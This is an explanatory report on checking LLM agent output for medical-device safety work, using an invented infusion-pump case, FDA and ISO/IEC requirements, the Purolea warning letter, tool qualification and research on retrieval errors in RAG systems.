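# Verifying What AI Agents Produce for Safety-Critical Software: Source Grounding, Automated Checks and Human Review

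## Why agent output needs checking, and which rules apply

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. An LLM agent is a program in which such a model also chooses and carries out steps, such as searching a company's files, opening a specification, running code or drafting a report. It uses the result of each step to choose the next. Engineers have begun to use LLM agents to draft requirements, hazard analyses, code, tests and quality records for products whose failure can injure people, such as medical devices. Each of these drafts is a work product, which somebody has to check before other people build on it.

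Medical-device makers have good reason to want help from AI agents. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes their safety work as heavy on documents and dependent on scarce experts. It cites a 2023 survey by three German business organisations in which 91% of respondents gave certification costs as a reason for discontinuing products in the EU. The same team reviewed 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on LLMs in safety engineering. The largest group, 38 papers, mainly used prompting, where the model works from its training and what the user types, without substantial access to other records. A maker's requirements and test reports are often confidential, so they are unlikely to be in the model's training data either.

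### Why fluent text can be false

An LLM can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact because it produces both the same way. It predicts wording that fits the context, and no step in that prediction checks the sentence against the world. For example, "the alarm sounded after 216 seconds" and "the alarm sounded after 261 seconds" are equally good English. Developers train models further to give accurate answers, and an agent with access to the test report can look up the correct figure. But it can still open the wrong version of the report, overlook a second document that affects the answer, or draw a conclusion that the report does not support. Because an agent builds on its own earlier output, an early error also becomes part of the input to later steps.

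An agent's draft may lack the gaps, vague phrases and margin queries that often show where a human author did not know enough. *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (Pharmaceutical Technology, 2026), by a quality lead at the drug maker Takeda and the chief executive of the company GxPilot, gives the example of a production record that omits a required check but still reads well. The article concludes that "fluency has no evidentiary value" unless a reader can trace the record back to approved sources and to a reviewer who is accountable for it.

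### An infusion pump with a late alarm

An invented case shows how small such an error can be. An infusion pump pushes a drug through tubing into a patient's vein at a set rate. If the tubing kinks, the drug stops arriving but the motor keeps pushing, so pressure builds behind the blockage. The software sounds an alarm when the pressure reaches a threshold. Under requirement SR-12 in the maker's files, this alarm must sound within 300 seconds of a blockage when the pump is running at 5 mL/h.

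How long the pressure takes to reach the threshold depends on the tubing, which stretches a little as the pressure rises. Its compliance is the extra volume it takes up for each unit of pressure, here 0.001 mL per mmHg. The pump has to fill that extra volume before the alarm can sound, so

delay = threshold pressure × compliance ÷ flow.

Release 1.0 has a threshold of 300 mmHg. The tubing takes up 300 × 0.001 = 0.30 mL, and at 5 mL/h the pump needs 0.06 hours, or 216 seconds, to deliver that. This meets SR-12 with 84 seconds to spare. In release 1.1 the engineers raise the threshold to 450 mmHg, perhaps because nurses complained of false alarms whenever a patient bent an arm. The tubing then takes up 0.45 mL, the pump needs 0.09 hours, and the alarm sounds after 324 seconds, which is 24 seconds too late. The highest threshold that meets SR-12 is about 417 mmHg. Nobody would notice the problem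 at faster rates, because at 50 mL/h the new release sounds its alarm after about 32 seconds.

The maker then has an LLM agent update the documentation for release 1.1. The agent writes that the pump still meets SR-12 and cites test report TR-07, which measured a delay of 216 seconds. The report exists, the measurement is accurate, and 216 is less than 300. But the testers measured release 1.0, and the agent's claim about release 1.1 is false.

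Gangopadhyay and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a very similar case. In a sample risk file entry, they note that a changed detection threshold may lengthen the alarm delay at low flow, so that a patient keeps receiving too little drug and staff don't respond in time.

The harm follows a series of reasonable actions. A manager reads that release 1.1 meets SR-12 and sees no reason to pay for another test, so the maker ships the release. Months later, a patient's infusion line blocks. The patient depends on a slow infusion of a concentrated drug to maintain their blood pressure, and the alarm is silent for almost five and a half minutes.

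An error in the requirement itself is harder to spot later in development. Suppose the agent had copied the limit into SR-12 as 3,000 seconds. The programmers would write code to that figure, the testers would test against it, and the pump would pass. The documents would all agree because they all used the figure in SR-12.

### Verification and validation

The rules for such products rely heavily on two terms that people mix up in everyday speech, verification and validation. NIST's *Verification*, an entry in a lexicon on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the term as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". The definition in NIST's *validation*, which comes from the quality standard ISO 9000:2015, instead calls for evidence that the requirements for a specific intended use have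 been fulfilled. For the pump, verification means showing that the alarm sounds within 300 seconds, as SR-12 requires. Validation includes showing that 300 seconds is soon enough for the patients and drugs the pump will be used with, so a pump can pass verification and still fail validation.

Both definitions depend on objective evidence, so verifying an agent's statement that the pump meets a requirement means checking the evidence itself.

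### What the three standards ask for

Three international standards shape most of this work for medical devices.

ISO 14971 covers risk management. The abstract of the current edition (ISO, 2019) describes a process, applied throughout a device's life, for identifying hazards, estimating and evaluating the risks, controlling them, and monitoring whether the controls work. Estimating a risk means putting values on the probability and severity of a harm. A risk control, such as the pump's blockage alarm, lowers one or the other. As Gangopadhyay and colleagues summarise the standard, the maker must also verify the controls, assess the remaining risk, and take account of what it learns once the device is in use. The records of this work make up the risk management file.

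IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle, including requirements, architecture, implementation, testing, release and maintenance. It does not cover validation and final release of the device, according to the abstract of the first edition, IEC (2006). The amendment, IEC (2015), sorts software into three safety classes by the worst harm that could occur after accounting for risk controls outside the software, such as a hardware cut-off or a second, independent software system.

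| Class | Worst case once outside controls count | What the maker documents |
|---|---|---|
| A | The software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or the risk is acceptable | Requirements, system tests, release |
| B | Unacceptable risk of an injury that is not serious | The above, plus architecture and further verification |
| C | Unacceptable risk of death or serious injury | The above, plus detailed design |

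The right-hand column follows the Johner Institute, a consultancy on device regulation that sees little value in grading the requirements by class. It advises developing all software to class C because it considers skipping detailed design or unit tests unprofessional whatever the class. A second edition of IEC 62304 would replace the three classes with two levels. It was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026).

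An unnoticed blockage can kill, so the pump's alarm software belongs in class C unless something outside the software makes the risk acceptable or limits the possible harm. If an agent wrongly records in the risk file that the pump has a hardware pressure cut-off, the risk may look acceptable without any help from the software. The software would then drop to class A, which does not require its architecture and detailed design to be documented, so the error would reduce the checking that might have exposed it.

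For TR-07, the clauses on testing matter most. Under the amendment, the maker of software in any class must confirm that it has tested or otherwise verified every requirement, and must retest after changes. The test record must include the result, the date, the test configuration, the person responsible and, as a separate item in IEC's list, the version of the software tested. So if the testers filled in TR-07 properly, the report the agent cites contains the fact that undermines its sentence, and a person or program only needs to compare two release numbers to find the problem.

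ISO 13485 covers a device maker's quality management system, including written procedures, control of documents and records, competent staff, design reviews and complaint handling. It has had legal force in the United States since 2 February 2026, when the 2016 edition became part of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) device rules. According to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, the framework now specifically requires risk management. Under eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), a maker must document a quality system that complies with the standard. The clause on design and development applies to makers of all medium-risk and high-risk devices, and of low-risk devices automated with software. If a maker fails to comply, its device is legally considered adulterated, even if it works.

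The FDA considers the new requirements substantially similar to the old ones, according to its questions and answers on the *Quality Management System Regulation*. A certificate of conformity with ISO 13485 does not exempt a manufacturer from FDA inspection. Inspectors may now also read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rule kept from them. A firm that lets an agent draft its internal audits should therefore expect an inspector to read them.

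### Following one hazard to its test

Traceability connects the standards. It consists of recorded links between hazards, requirements, design, code, tests and test results. The following is one chain of these links for the pump.

1. Hazard: the pump stops delivering the drug.
2. Hazardous situation: a patient who depends on the drug receives none, and no nurse knows.
3. Risk control: an alarm alerts the staff to a blockage.
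4. Requirement: SR-12, alarm within 300 seconds at 5 mL/h.
5. Design and code: the pressure threshold, and the routine that compares the sensor reading with it.
6. Test: block the line at 5 mL/h and time the alarm.
7. Result: TR-07, 216 seconds, pass, on release 1.0.

An inspector can read the chain downwards to see that the maker has controlled the hazard and tested the control. An engineer who changes the threshold at step 5 can also follow the links up to SR-12 and the patient, and down to a test result that no longer applies to the product.

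A link, however, records only that two items belong together, not that one supports the other. This matters a good deal once agents write the links. The agent's sentence about release 1.1 links SR-12 to TR-07, so the chain looks complete, and a tool that only counts requirements without a linked test would pass it.

### The Purolea warning letter

The duties above apply regardless of who or what wrote the first draft. The FDA has applied this principle to AI agents in a case about drugs.

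Purolea Cosmetics Lab, in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic products, including two labelled for the relief of shingles and genital herpes. The FDA inspected the plant from 28 to 30 October 2025 and issued a warning letter on 2 April 2026 (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab MARCS-CMS 722591*, 2026). The firm had told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had created its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records (the documents that set out how to make and check each batch). Nobody had reviewed the agents' work adequately, and the FDA treated this as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a drug maker's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications.

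The investigators also found that the firm had distributed its drugs without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specification. The owner replied that they had not known of the requirement because the AI agent had never told them.

The letter drew wide attention in the industry. It was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, by the count in NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI*. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), the earlier letters concerned whether an AI system was itself a medical device, and this was the first about a company's use of AI as a compliance tool.

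Yet AI was a small part of what was wrong at Purolea. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves inside the plant, and a loading door that opened directly onto the manufacturing area. The firm released products without testing them for microbes. It did not adequately test its ingredients, some of which carried a risk of a contaminant that has killed people elsewhere. Its quality unit did not ensure that anyone reviewed the batch records before release. Nichols (2026), in *What the Purolea Warning Letter Really Means for AI in Medtech*, argues that the real fault was the lack of a working quality unit, and that a better agent would have changed nothing because there was no quality system to receive its drafts. Nichols works for Greenlight Guru, which sells quality-management software and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The FDA Group, a consultancy that also has services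 to sell, reads the case in much the same way in its *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown*.

The letter largely supports them. The FDA relied on an existing rule about quality units and needed no new one for AI. It identified no false statements in the documents the agents wrote, so the case is evidence of missing review but does not show how often agents err. The process validation problem was different because it was an omission, and a reviewer who goes through a draft line by line sees only what is in it. A quality unit can catch a missing activity only if its members already know the rule or compare the draft with a list of what the rules require.

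The regulation the FDA cited does not bind the maker of an infusion pump. Nichols considers the duties for device makers almost identical, though some of the sections cited in the article, such as 820.20 and 820.30, have been empty in the eCFR since the new rule replaced their content with ISO 13485. Nichols also asks two questions that apply regardless of the section numbers: can a device maker trace each AI-assisted document from the draft to the signature of the qualified person who approved it, and can it show that no such document took effect without that approval?

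Purolea had stopped production by the time of the FDA's letter. The FDA wrote that if the company resumes production and uses AI, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The agency did not specify how thorough that review has to be, and its wording applies equally to a master production record and a corrected typing error.

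## Deciding how much checking each use needs

The FDA gives device makers more detailed advice in *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (issued 3 February 2026), which explains how to match the effort spent on checking software to the harm its failure could cause. The guidance is not binding, so a maker may use another method that satisfies the regulations. It covers software that a maker uses in production or in its quality management system, and its examples include AI tools. An agent that drafts procedures or sorts complaints is therefore covered.

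The guidance does not cover verifying software that is itself a medical device or part of one. If an agent writes the pump's alarm routine, the maker must still verify that routine under the rules for device development, however well the agent has performed elsewhere.

### From intended use to record

ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to validate quality-system software for its intended use, with effort in proportion to the risk. One program can have several uses with different risks, so the FDA starts by asking what each feature is for. Software that automates a quality process or maintains a required quality record is a direct part of the quality system. Software for general record-keeping only supports the system and usually needs less validation. Email and accounting programs do not need to be validated.

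The agency gives the example of a spreadsheet. If staff only type in time and temperature readings from a curing process, the maker may only need to assess the vendor and install the program properly. If somebody adds a formula that calculates statistics from those readings to monitor the process, the maker may have to validate the formula too. With an agent, a user can similarly move to a use that needs more checking just by typing a different request. The maker therefore has to write down which uses it permits, and preferably limit the agent's access to what those uses require.

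Next, the maker lists the ways the feature could fail. The list should include every reasonably foreseeable failure, even if it is unlikely. The FDA gives a power cut as an example. An agent citing TR-07 for the wrong release is clearly foreseeable, since people have long picked up old versions of documents by mistake.

The maker then decides whether each failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. If it could, the feature has what the FDA calls high process risk. Software that judges whether a product is acceptable "with limited or no additional human awareness or review" is generally high risk, as is software that produces instructions patients need to use a device safely. Logging complaints, routing corrective actions and collecting data for people to review are generally not high risk. The FDA accepts that risk lies on a spectrum, and a maker can use more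 grades than these two.

The rating determines the assurance activities, the FDA's term for the work that gives a maker confidence in the software. The maker matches this work to the harm a patient could suffer if the feature is high-risk, and otherwise considers only the damage to the process. The work may include assessing the vendor, scripted testing with written steps and expected results, and unscripted testing, where testers explore the software or guess where it will break. Scripted tests suit high-risk features, but the FDA lets the maker choose. A maker can do less of this work if other controls would catch a failure, such as verifying all the outputs of a process.

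Finally, the maker keeps a record of the intended use, the risk analysis, the tests, any problems, the conclusion, and who did the work and when. In the FDA's sample record, a tester types text into a number field of a spreadsheet and gets an error. The maker adds a rule that allows only numbers, repeats the test and accepts the spreadsheet. The FDA prefers the software's existing logs over screenshots and paper. An agent's log can be useful evidence if it records which version of TR-07 the agent opened.

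### The same feature with and without a human check

Two of the FDA's examples involve nearly the same stock-control feature. In the first, a company's planning software orders materials and has them delivered to the production line. A fault could send the wrong material, but a qualified person checks everything before use and should reject it, and the company rates the risk as intermediate. In the second, the software checks the materials instead of a qualified person, and the company rates the risk as high.

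The ordering software may be equally reliable in both cases. The lower rating assumes that the human check works, but the example gives no measurement of how often it does. Suppose 100 of 10,000 deliveries are wrong. A person who catches 99% of the errors lets one through and a person who catches 70% lets through 30, yet both makers could give the feature the same rating.

The premise is reasonable for a drum of material, because its label either matches the order or does not. The agent's statement about SR-12 is harder to check. The reviewer sees a real report and a correct figure, and has to think to ask which release the testers used. The reviewer also needs to open TR-07, because reading only the agent's summary would repeat the agent's mistake. Experiments can test whether people reliably do this under ordinary working conditions.

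### Validating the tool or verifying its output

To use a tool safely, a maker can validate it thoroughly enough to rely on its output without further checks, or verify every output and rely less on the tool. The aviation and car industries have long had to make this choice for tools such as code generators and test programs.

DO-178C is the main software standard in aviation, and its companion DO-330 covers tools. RTCA, a US body that develops aviation standards, published both in 2011. A tool needs qualification, meaning formal evidence that it is fit for its job, if it replaces, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output as the standard prescribes. For example, a code generator needs qualification if engineers skip reviewing its code, but not if they carry out all the usual reviews and tests.

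DO-330 has five levels of tool qualification. The strictest applies to tools that could put an error into the most critical software. The lightest applies to many tools that could only miss an error, such as a program that checks test results. At the stricter levels, a company needs evidence of how the tool's developers specified, built and tested it. A company that rents access to a commercial LLM would struggle to get this evidence.

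The car standard ISO 26262 covers tools in its eighth part. For each use of a tool, a company makes two judgements.

- Tool impact: could a fault in the tool introduce an error into a safety-related product, or fail to detect one? If not, the tool needs no qualification.
- Tool error detection: if it could, how confident is the company that it would prevent or detect the wrong output? With high confidence, the tool again needs no qualification. With medium or low confidence, the company must qualify it, for example by validating the tool or evaluating how its supplier developed it.

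ISO 26262 requires the company to grade its confidence in the later check and justify the grade, whereas the maker in the FDA's stock-control example assumes that the check works.

### Why verifying the output suits an agent better

Conventional tools are easier to validate than AI agents because their faults tend to be repeatable. If a compiler mistranslates a pattern of code, it usually does so every time, and its supplier can warn users to avoid the pattern. An LLM normally chooses its words partly at random, so an agent may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Developers can reduce this variation, but a small change in the wording of a request or in the available files can still change the answer, so nobody can list in advance all the requests that will go wrong.

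Testing can still put a limit on the error rate. If an agent gets each case wrong with probability *p*, and the cases are independent, its chance of getting *n* cases right in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below 1%, a maker needs 299 test cases without an error. For a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. The result applies only to work similar to the test cases, and a new version of the model can make it out of date. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1% would get about four of 400 hazard entries wrong, and the test would not show which four, but a maker that checks each entry has a chance of finding them.

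Verifying everything may use up much of the time the agent saved. At ten minutes each, 400 hazard entries take about 67 hours to check. Some outputs also take as much work to verify as to produce. If an agent reports that no complaint mentions a late alarm, a reviewer can confirm this only by searching the complaints again.

Some agents can also take actions, such as sending an email or changing a record, and a later review may come too late to prevent harm. A maker that relies on verifying the output should therefore restrict the agent to drafts and proposals that take effect only after somebody approves them.

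Rule checks can take over part of the work, which leaves reviewers more time for questions that need judgement. For example, a short program that compares the release number in a claim with the one in the cited report gives the same result every time. The maker can validate it with a few scripted tests, including some with mismatched release numbers and one where the report has no release number.

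Under the FDA's guidance, a maker that verifies every output can do less of the other validation work, but it still has to validate the agent for its intended use. For a drafting agent, the remaining work might be a vendor assessment and a moderate set of tests to show which mistakes reviewers should look for.

### A stricter European draft for medicines

*Annex 22*, a draft addition to the rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines, would keep LLMs out of some uses altogether. The European Commission and PIC/S, a cooperation scheme for drug inspectorates, consulted on it jointly. The annex would not apply to an infusion pump, but a pump maker also has to decide whether to exclude LLMs from some uses.

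The draft covers AI in critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. It says firms should not use generative AI or LLMs in these applications, but may use them in less critical ones if qualified staff take responsibility for ensuring that the outputs are suitable.

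In the FDA's stock-control example, adding a human check lowers the risk rating. The draft annex has no such provision for an LLM in a critical application. A firm might argue that a reviewer's approval makes the LLM's impact indirect, so that the application is no longer critical, but the draft does not settle this.

PIC/S also sets stricter requirements for human checks on the models it does allow. If a firm tests a model less because a person makes the final decision, it should monitor that person's training and performance as it would for any other manual process. Depending on the risk, the firm may have to review or test every output. The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the firm has to know how often its staff make mistakes.

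The case for excluding LLMs is weaker if it rests only on their varying output. An agent that cited TR-07 for release 1.1 on every run would be consistent but still wrong. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) describes problems that consistent output would not solve. A firm often does not know what an LLM's training data contained, so it cannot prove that its test cases were new to the model. An LLM may also make up its explanation after giving the answer, and the probabilities it assigns to words do not measure whether a statement is true.

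Those problems make it hard to validate an LLM as a tool, but they matter less if qualified people verify each output against its sources. This is the main reason to question excluding LLMs completely.

The draft's exclusion is still only a proposal, and regulators may relax it. In February 2026, industry representatives asked to be allowed to use LLMs in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework, according to meeting notes from the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026). The EMA held an expert workshop on the annex on 30 June and 1 July. According to its summary of the event, a 2025 consultation had suggested support for potentially allowing such models in medicines manufacturing. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, give early 2027 as the planned publication date.

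### What the next IEC 62304 will leave out

The second edition of IEC 62304 would not cover how device makers validate a drafting agent. The draft scope in *BS EN IEC 62304 BS EN 62304 Ed2. Medical device software*, published for comment by BSI, the British standards body, excludes the validation of quality-system software and of tools used to design devices. It refers readers to ISO/TR 80002-2, a technical report from 2017. The new edition would cover AI inside a health product, but an agent that drafts the pump's hazard entries is outside the product. Any code the agent writes for the pump becomes part of the product, so the standard would apply to it as it would to a programmer's code.

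Secondary sources disagree about when the new edition will appear. Critical Software, an engineering company that sells help with the standard, wrote that the final draft stage began on 22 May 2026 and that publication was likely in late 2026 or early 2027. But the responsible committee's business plan (IEC, 2026) gives a target of 2028.

The plan fits with the Johner Institute's July 2026 report that the working group had received almost 1,500 comments on its first committee draft and was preparing a second, which comes well before the final draft. The institute thought publication might slip to 2029. For now, a device maker should plan around the current edition and its three safety classes.

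The working group also wants effort to depend on risk. According to the Johner Institute, the group's design specification gives review methods ranging from pair programming, where two programmers work on the same code together, to formal review for the most demanding work.

### One agent, three uses

Suppose the pump maker buys a single agent to find documents, draft hazard entries and close customer complaints without review. The maker should check each use differently, even though the model and vendor are the same. The ratings below follow the FDA's method, but the one for hazard entries is more cautious than in the FDA's examples.

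| Use | Foreseeable failure | Process risk | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding documents | The agent returns an old report or misses a relevant one | Not high, if an engineer reads the originals and does not rely on the list being complete | Vendor assessment and exploratory tests; the engineer opens every document they rely on |
| Drafting hazard entries | The agent states something false or leaves out a hazard | High until the maker has evidence that its reviewers catch such errors | Scripted tests; a qualified person checks every entry against its sources and looks separately for missing hazards |
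| Closing complaints without review | The agent closes a report of a dangerous fault | High | The maker does not allow it; the agent proposes a decision and a qualified person makes it |

**Finding documents.** An engineer asks for the test reports on SR-12, opens them and draws their own conclusion. If the agent returns an old report, the engineer can tell from its release number. The maker might test the agent with 30 questions that have known answers, including several where both an old and a new version of a report exist. The maker can record the results in a page or two.

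The rating changes if somebody relies on the search being complete. In an FDA example, the maker rates a data-analysis program's connections to company databases as high risk because faulty data could hide a quality problem. Similarly, an engineer might ask the agent whether any customer has reported a late alarm, get no results and conclude that the alarm works. With no results, the engineer has no document to check, so the maker should require a separate search of the complaint database with fixed search terms, and a person should review what it finds.

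**Drafting hazard entries.** Engineers use hazard entries to decide which risk controls the pump needs. A false entry, such as the imaginary hardware cut-off, can also lower the software's safety class. The reasoning in the stock-control example implies that a qualified reviewer would be enough to bring the rating down. But checking a hazard entry is much harder than reading a label, and the draft may omit a hazard.

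ISO 26262 leads to a similar result. An error in a hazard entry could affect safety, so the tool has an impact. Without evidence about its reviewers, the maker could hardly claim high confidence that they would detect the error. It should start with the high rating and lower it only if its own results justify doing so. Until then, reviewers should check every entry. Checking only a sample would let the maker estimate the error rate but would leave most of the wrong entries in the file.

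**Closing complaints without review.** The FDA lists automated logging and tracking of complaints as generally not high risk. Closing a complaint is riskier because it ends the investigation, while logging it leaves the decision to somebody else. Suppose a nurse reports that the pump stayed silent for more than five minutes after a line kinked. The agent finds TR-07, concludes that the alarm works and closes the complaint as a user error. That complaint may have been the maker's first sign that release 1.1 is dangerous.

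In a comparable FDA example, a program prompts staff to decide whether a faulty product that has already left the company needs a correction or removal. The maker rates this function as high risk because if it fails, a necessary correction may never begin. A wrongly closed complaint can have the same result. It can also cause the maker to miss a legal deadline, since US rules generally allow 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused.

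With no human review, the maker would have to rely entirely on validating the agent. Suppose the maker receives 2,000 complaints a year, of which 20 point to a serious danger. To be 95% confident that the agent misses fewer than 1% of serious complaints, the maker would need to test it on 299 of them without a miss. These would take about 15 years to collect, and older ones may concern different pumps. The maker could write artificial complaints instead, but these may lack the vague and misleading descriptions that make real ones difficult.

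Changing the use is far easier. The agent can summarise each complaint, find related reports and suggest a decision, while a qualified person reads the original complaint and decides whether to close it. A fixed rule can send any complaint that mentions an alarm, an injury or a death to a senior reviewer first. The maker should also remove the agent's permission to close complaints in the database, so that a badly worded request cannot cause the agent to close one.

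## Preparing the sources and recording where each statement comes from

A reviewer can check an agent's draft against its sources only if the maker controls those sources and the agent records which ones it used. Agents usually get their sources through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Somebody collects the documents, and software splits them into passages and indexes the passages. The software then retrieves the passages that match a question and adds them to the LLM's input, and the LLM writes an answer from them. An agent may search several times before it writes. Each step can introduce an error that later steps rarely correct.

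### Collecting the documents

Suppose the pump maker starts with a shared folder containing two versions of the requirements specification, a test plan that nobody approved, and reports on a sister model with a different pressure sensor. The LLM will receive passages from these files as plain text, often with no sign of which file is current. Gangopadhyay and colleagues therefore want the intake software to preserve each document's identity, version, source, date and type. The maker should also record whether somebody has approved each document.

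These fields would not prevent the agent's mistake. TR-07 is in its latest approved version, so a filter that removes obsolete documents would keep it. The maker needs one more field to record the model and release that each document covers.

| Field | Entry for TR-07 | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | TR-07, blockage alarm delay | Confusing two reports with similar titles |
| Document version | 2 | Citing a withdrawn version |
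| Date | 14 March 2025 | Overlooking later changes |
| Type | Test report | Treating a planned test as a completed one |
| Approval status | Approved | Relying on a draft |
| Model and release covered | Standard model, release 1.0 | Citing the test for release 1.1 or the sister model |

The maker should keep the exact file as well as a link to it. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) describes a test of RAG on public manuals. When the researchers rechecked a United Nations agency's procurement manual, they found that the public PDF contained amended text, while their citation was for the original 2021 edition. They now archive the files.

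Software also has to read each file correctly. If it misreads a page's structure, for example by merging two blocks of text, passages become harder to find later. In one comparison in *How Do Document Parsers Break?* (2026), structural errors reduced the share of questions for which the right evidence appeared in the top five results from 66.7% to 49.2%.

A search can't find a document that nobody loaded into the index. The maker can catch missing documents with a rule check that compares the index with its official document register. For example, if the register lists 412 approved documents and the index holds 409, somebody has to find the three missing documents.

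### Splitting them into passages

RAG software splits documents into passages, or chunks, typically of a few hundred words. Giving the model full documents instead of retrieved passages can work badly. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (2025), GPT-4o answered 59.0% of questions correctly without the regulations, 59.6% with the full documents and 70.9% with retrieved passages. Newer models handle long inputs better, so the gap may now be smaller.

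The simplest method cuts the text after a fixed number of characters, even in the middle of a table. One chunk of TR-07 might then end with the column headings, and the next might begin "5, 300, 216, pass". The release number is on the cover page, in a third chunk. An LLM that receives only the row of results cannot tell which release the testers used.

*Structure-Aware Chunking for Tabular Data in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Guttal, Magotra and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps table rows whole where possible and writes the column name next to each value. With keyword search, the top result was a relevant chunk for 75% of queries, compared with 37% for ordinary splitting. But the test favours this method because a chunk counted as relevant only if it contained both the contract's name and the question's label, which are two fields of the same row. Adding column names without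 respecting the row boundaries gave worse results than ordinary splitting.

In *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents*, Taiwo and Yusoff (2026) had people judge which chunks from 60 company documents were relevant. The first relevant chunk ranked higher when documents were split at headings than when they were split into fixed lengths (0.64 against 0.58, where 1 means that a relevant chunk always comes first). On engineering diagrams, no method scored above 0.11. A pump maker should therefore not expect text search to find a fact that appears only in a circuit diagram.

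Procedures can also run over a page break. The system in *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (2026), which suggests tools for aircraft engine maintenance, treats every page as a separate unit, so it can retrieve the start of a procedure without the rest. Software can reduce this risk by retrieving the neighbouring passages too. It should also copy the register entry onto every chunk, so that the row with 216 seconds always carries "release 1.0".

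### Finding the right passage

Many systems find passages by vector search. A model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question the same way, and the software returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Keyword search instead looks for shared words, and is often better at finding exact identifiers such as SR-12.

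Vector search can perform poorly on technical manuals. Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, tested it on manuals from the shipbuilder Fincantieri, with questions about 25 faults. The right passage was among the four retrieved only 41% of the time. When the researchers replaced the manuals' technical terms with everyday synonyms, the rate fell to 19%. The search never found the right passage for five of the 25 faults, even with the correct terms.

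The answers were better than these figures suggest, because the LLM could often adapt a similar procedure. The best model wrongly answered 8% of questions that used the manual's terms and named the right manual, and 36% of questions that lacked either. Adapting a similar procedure may help a ship's engineer in an emergency, but it is dangerous in a safety file if the similar document describes a different pump.

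Near-identical documents are especially hard for a search to tell apart. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, searched 362 non-disclosure agreements, and more than 95% of the retrieved passages came from the wrong agreement. One question named the company Evelozcity, but the search returned the heading of another company's agreement. Adding a short summary of the whole document to each passage roughly halved the mismatch rate across four kinds of legal document. Test reports for two variants of a pump can be just as similar, and even a halved error rate would be far too high for a safety file.

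Versions cause the same problem. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary RAG and a version-aware system on 869 questions about software documentation that existed in many versions. Ordinary RAG answered 34% to 58% correctly, depending on the LLM, and the version-aware system 84% to 94%. On amended British laws, the ranges were 21% to 26% and 68% to 75%. The researchers built both the version-aware system and the test questions, but ordinary RAG has a clear weakness here because a version number is a tiny part of a passage and barely affects the embedding.

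Most of the improvement came from having the software work out which document and version the question concerns, then search only there. With one LLM, a plain filter on the version labels scored 85.5% and a more elaborate graph of versions scored 86.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The pump maker can do the same by restricting a search for test results to the standard model and release 1.1. If nobody has tested that release, the search correctly returns nothing. If a document covers several releases, as the tubing specification does, its register entry needs to list all of them, or the filter will wrongly exclude the document. "Latest version" is also ambiguous if the maker issues a corrected release 1.0.1 after 1.1. Stuhlmann and colleagues did not test such parallel lines of releases.

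A later document can also overrule an earlier one while using completely different words. For the pump, a change note might read "pressure threshold raised to 450 mmHg" without mentioning SR-12 or the alarm delay. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) examines this problem in several fields, including drug records, where a recall may supersede an approval. Its test required a correct answer and, for every outdated document retrieved, a document that superseded it. On FDA drug records, vector search met this standard for 6.4% of queries. A two-stage search, which first found a relevant record, then looked up other records on the same drug and applied rules about which type overrules which, met it for 77.4%. Bacellar attributes the remaining failures to queries that did not clearly identify the drug.

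### Writing an answer when the evidence is missing

An empty search result is useful only if the agent reports it. To simulate documents that were never loaded, *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets. An agent that combined vector and keyword search declined to answer 77% of the time on average and gave an unsupported wrong answer 13% of the time. A version that used only explicit word searches did better, at 83% and 8%, perhaps because a series of failed searches is a clearer sign that the evidence is missing.

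When the retrieved text lacks a fact, a model can also wrongly state that something did not happen. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives an example in which a model was asked how much money a company raised in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but not fundraising, and the model answered that the company had raised nothing.

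Models are more likely to answer wrongly when a passage is related to the question but doesn't contain the answer. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked models which disease a drug treats and included "not enough information" among the options. One model chose that option 84% of the time when the passage did not mention the disease or its family, but only 55% when the passage named the broader family. Across three models, about half of the extra answers given when the family was named were wrong. Instructing the models to decline in such cases did not solve the problem. For the pump, a brochure stating that "pumps in this series detect blockages within five minutes" might have the same effect on a question about release 1.1.

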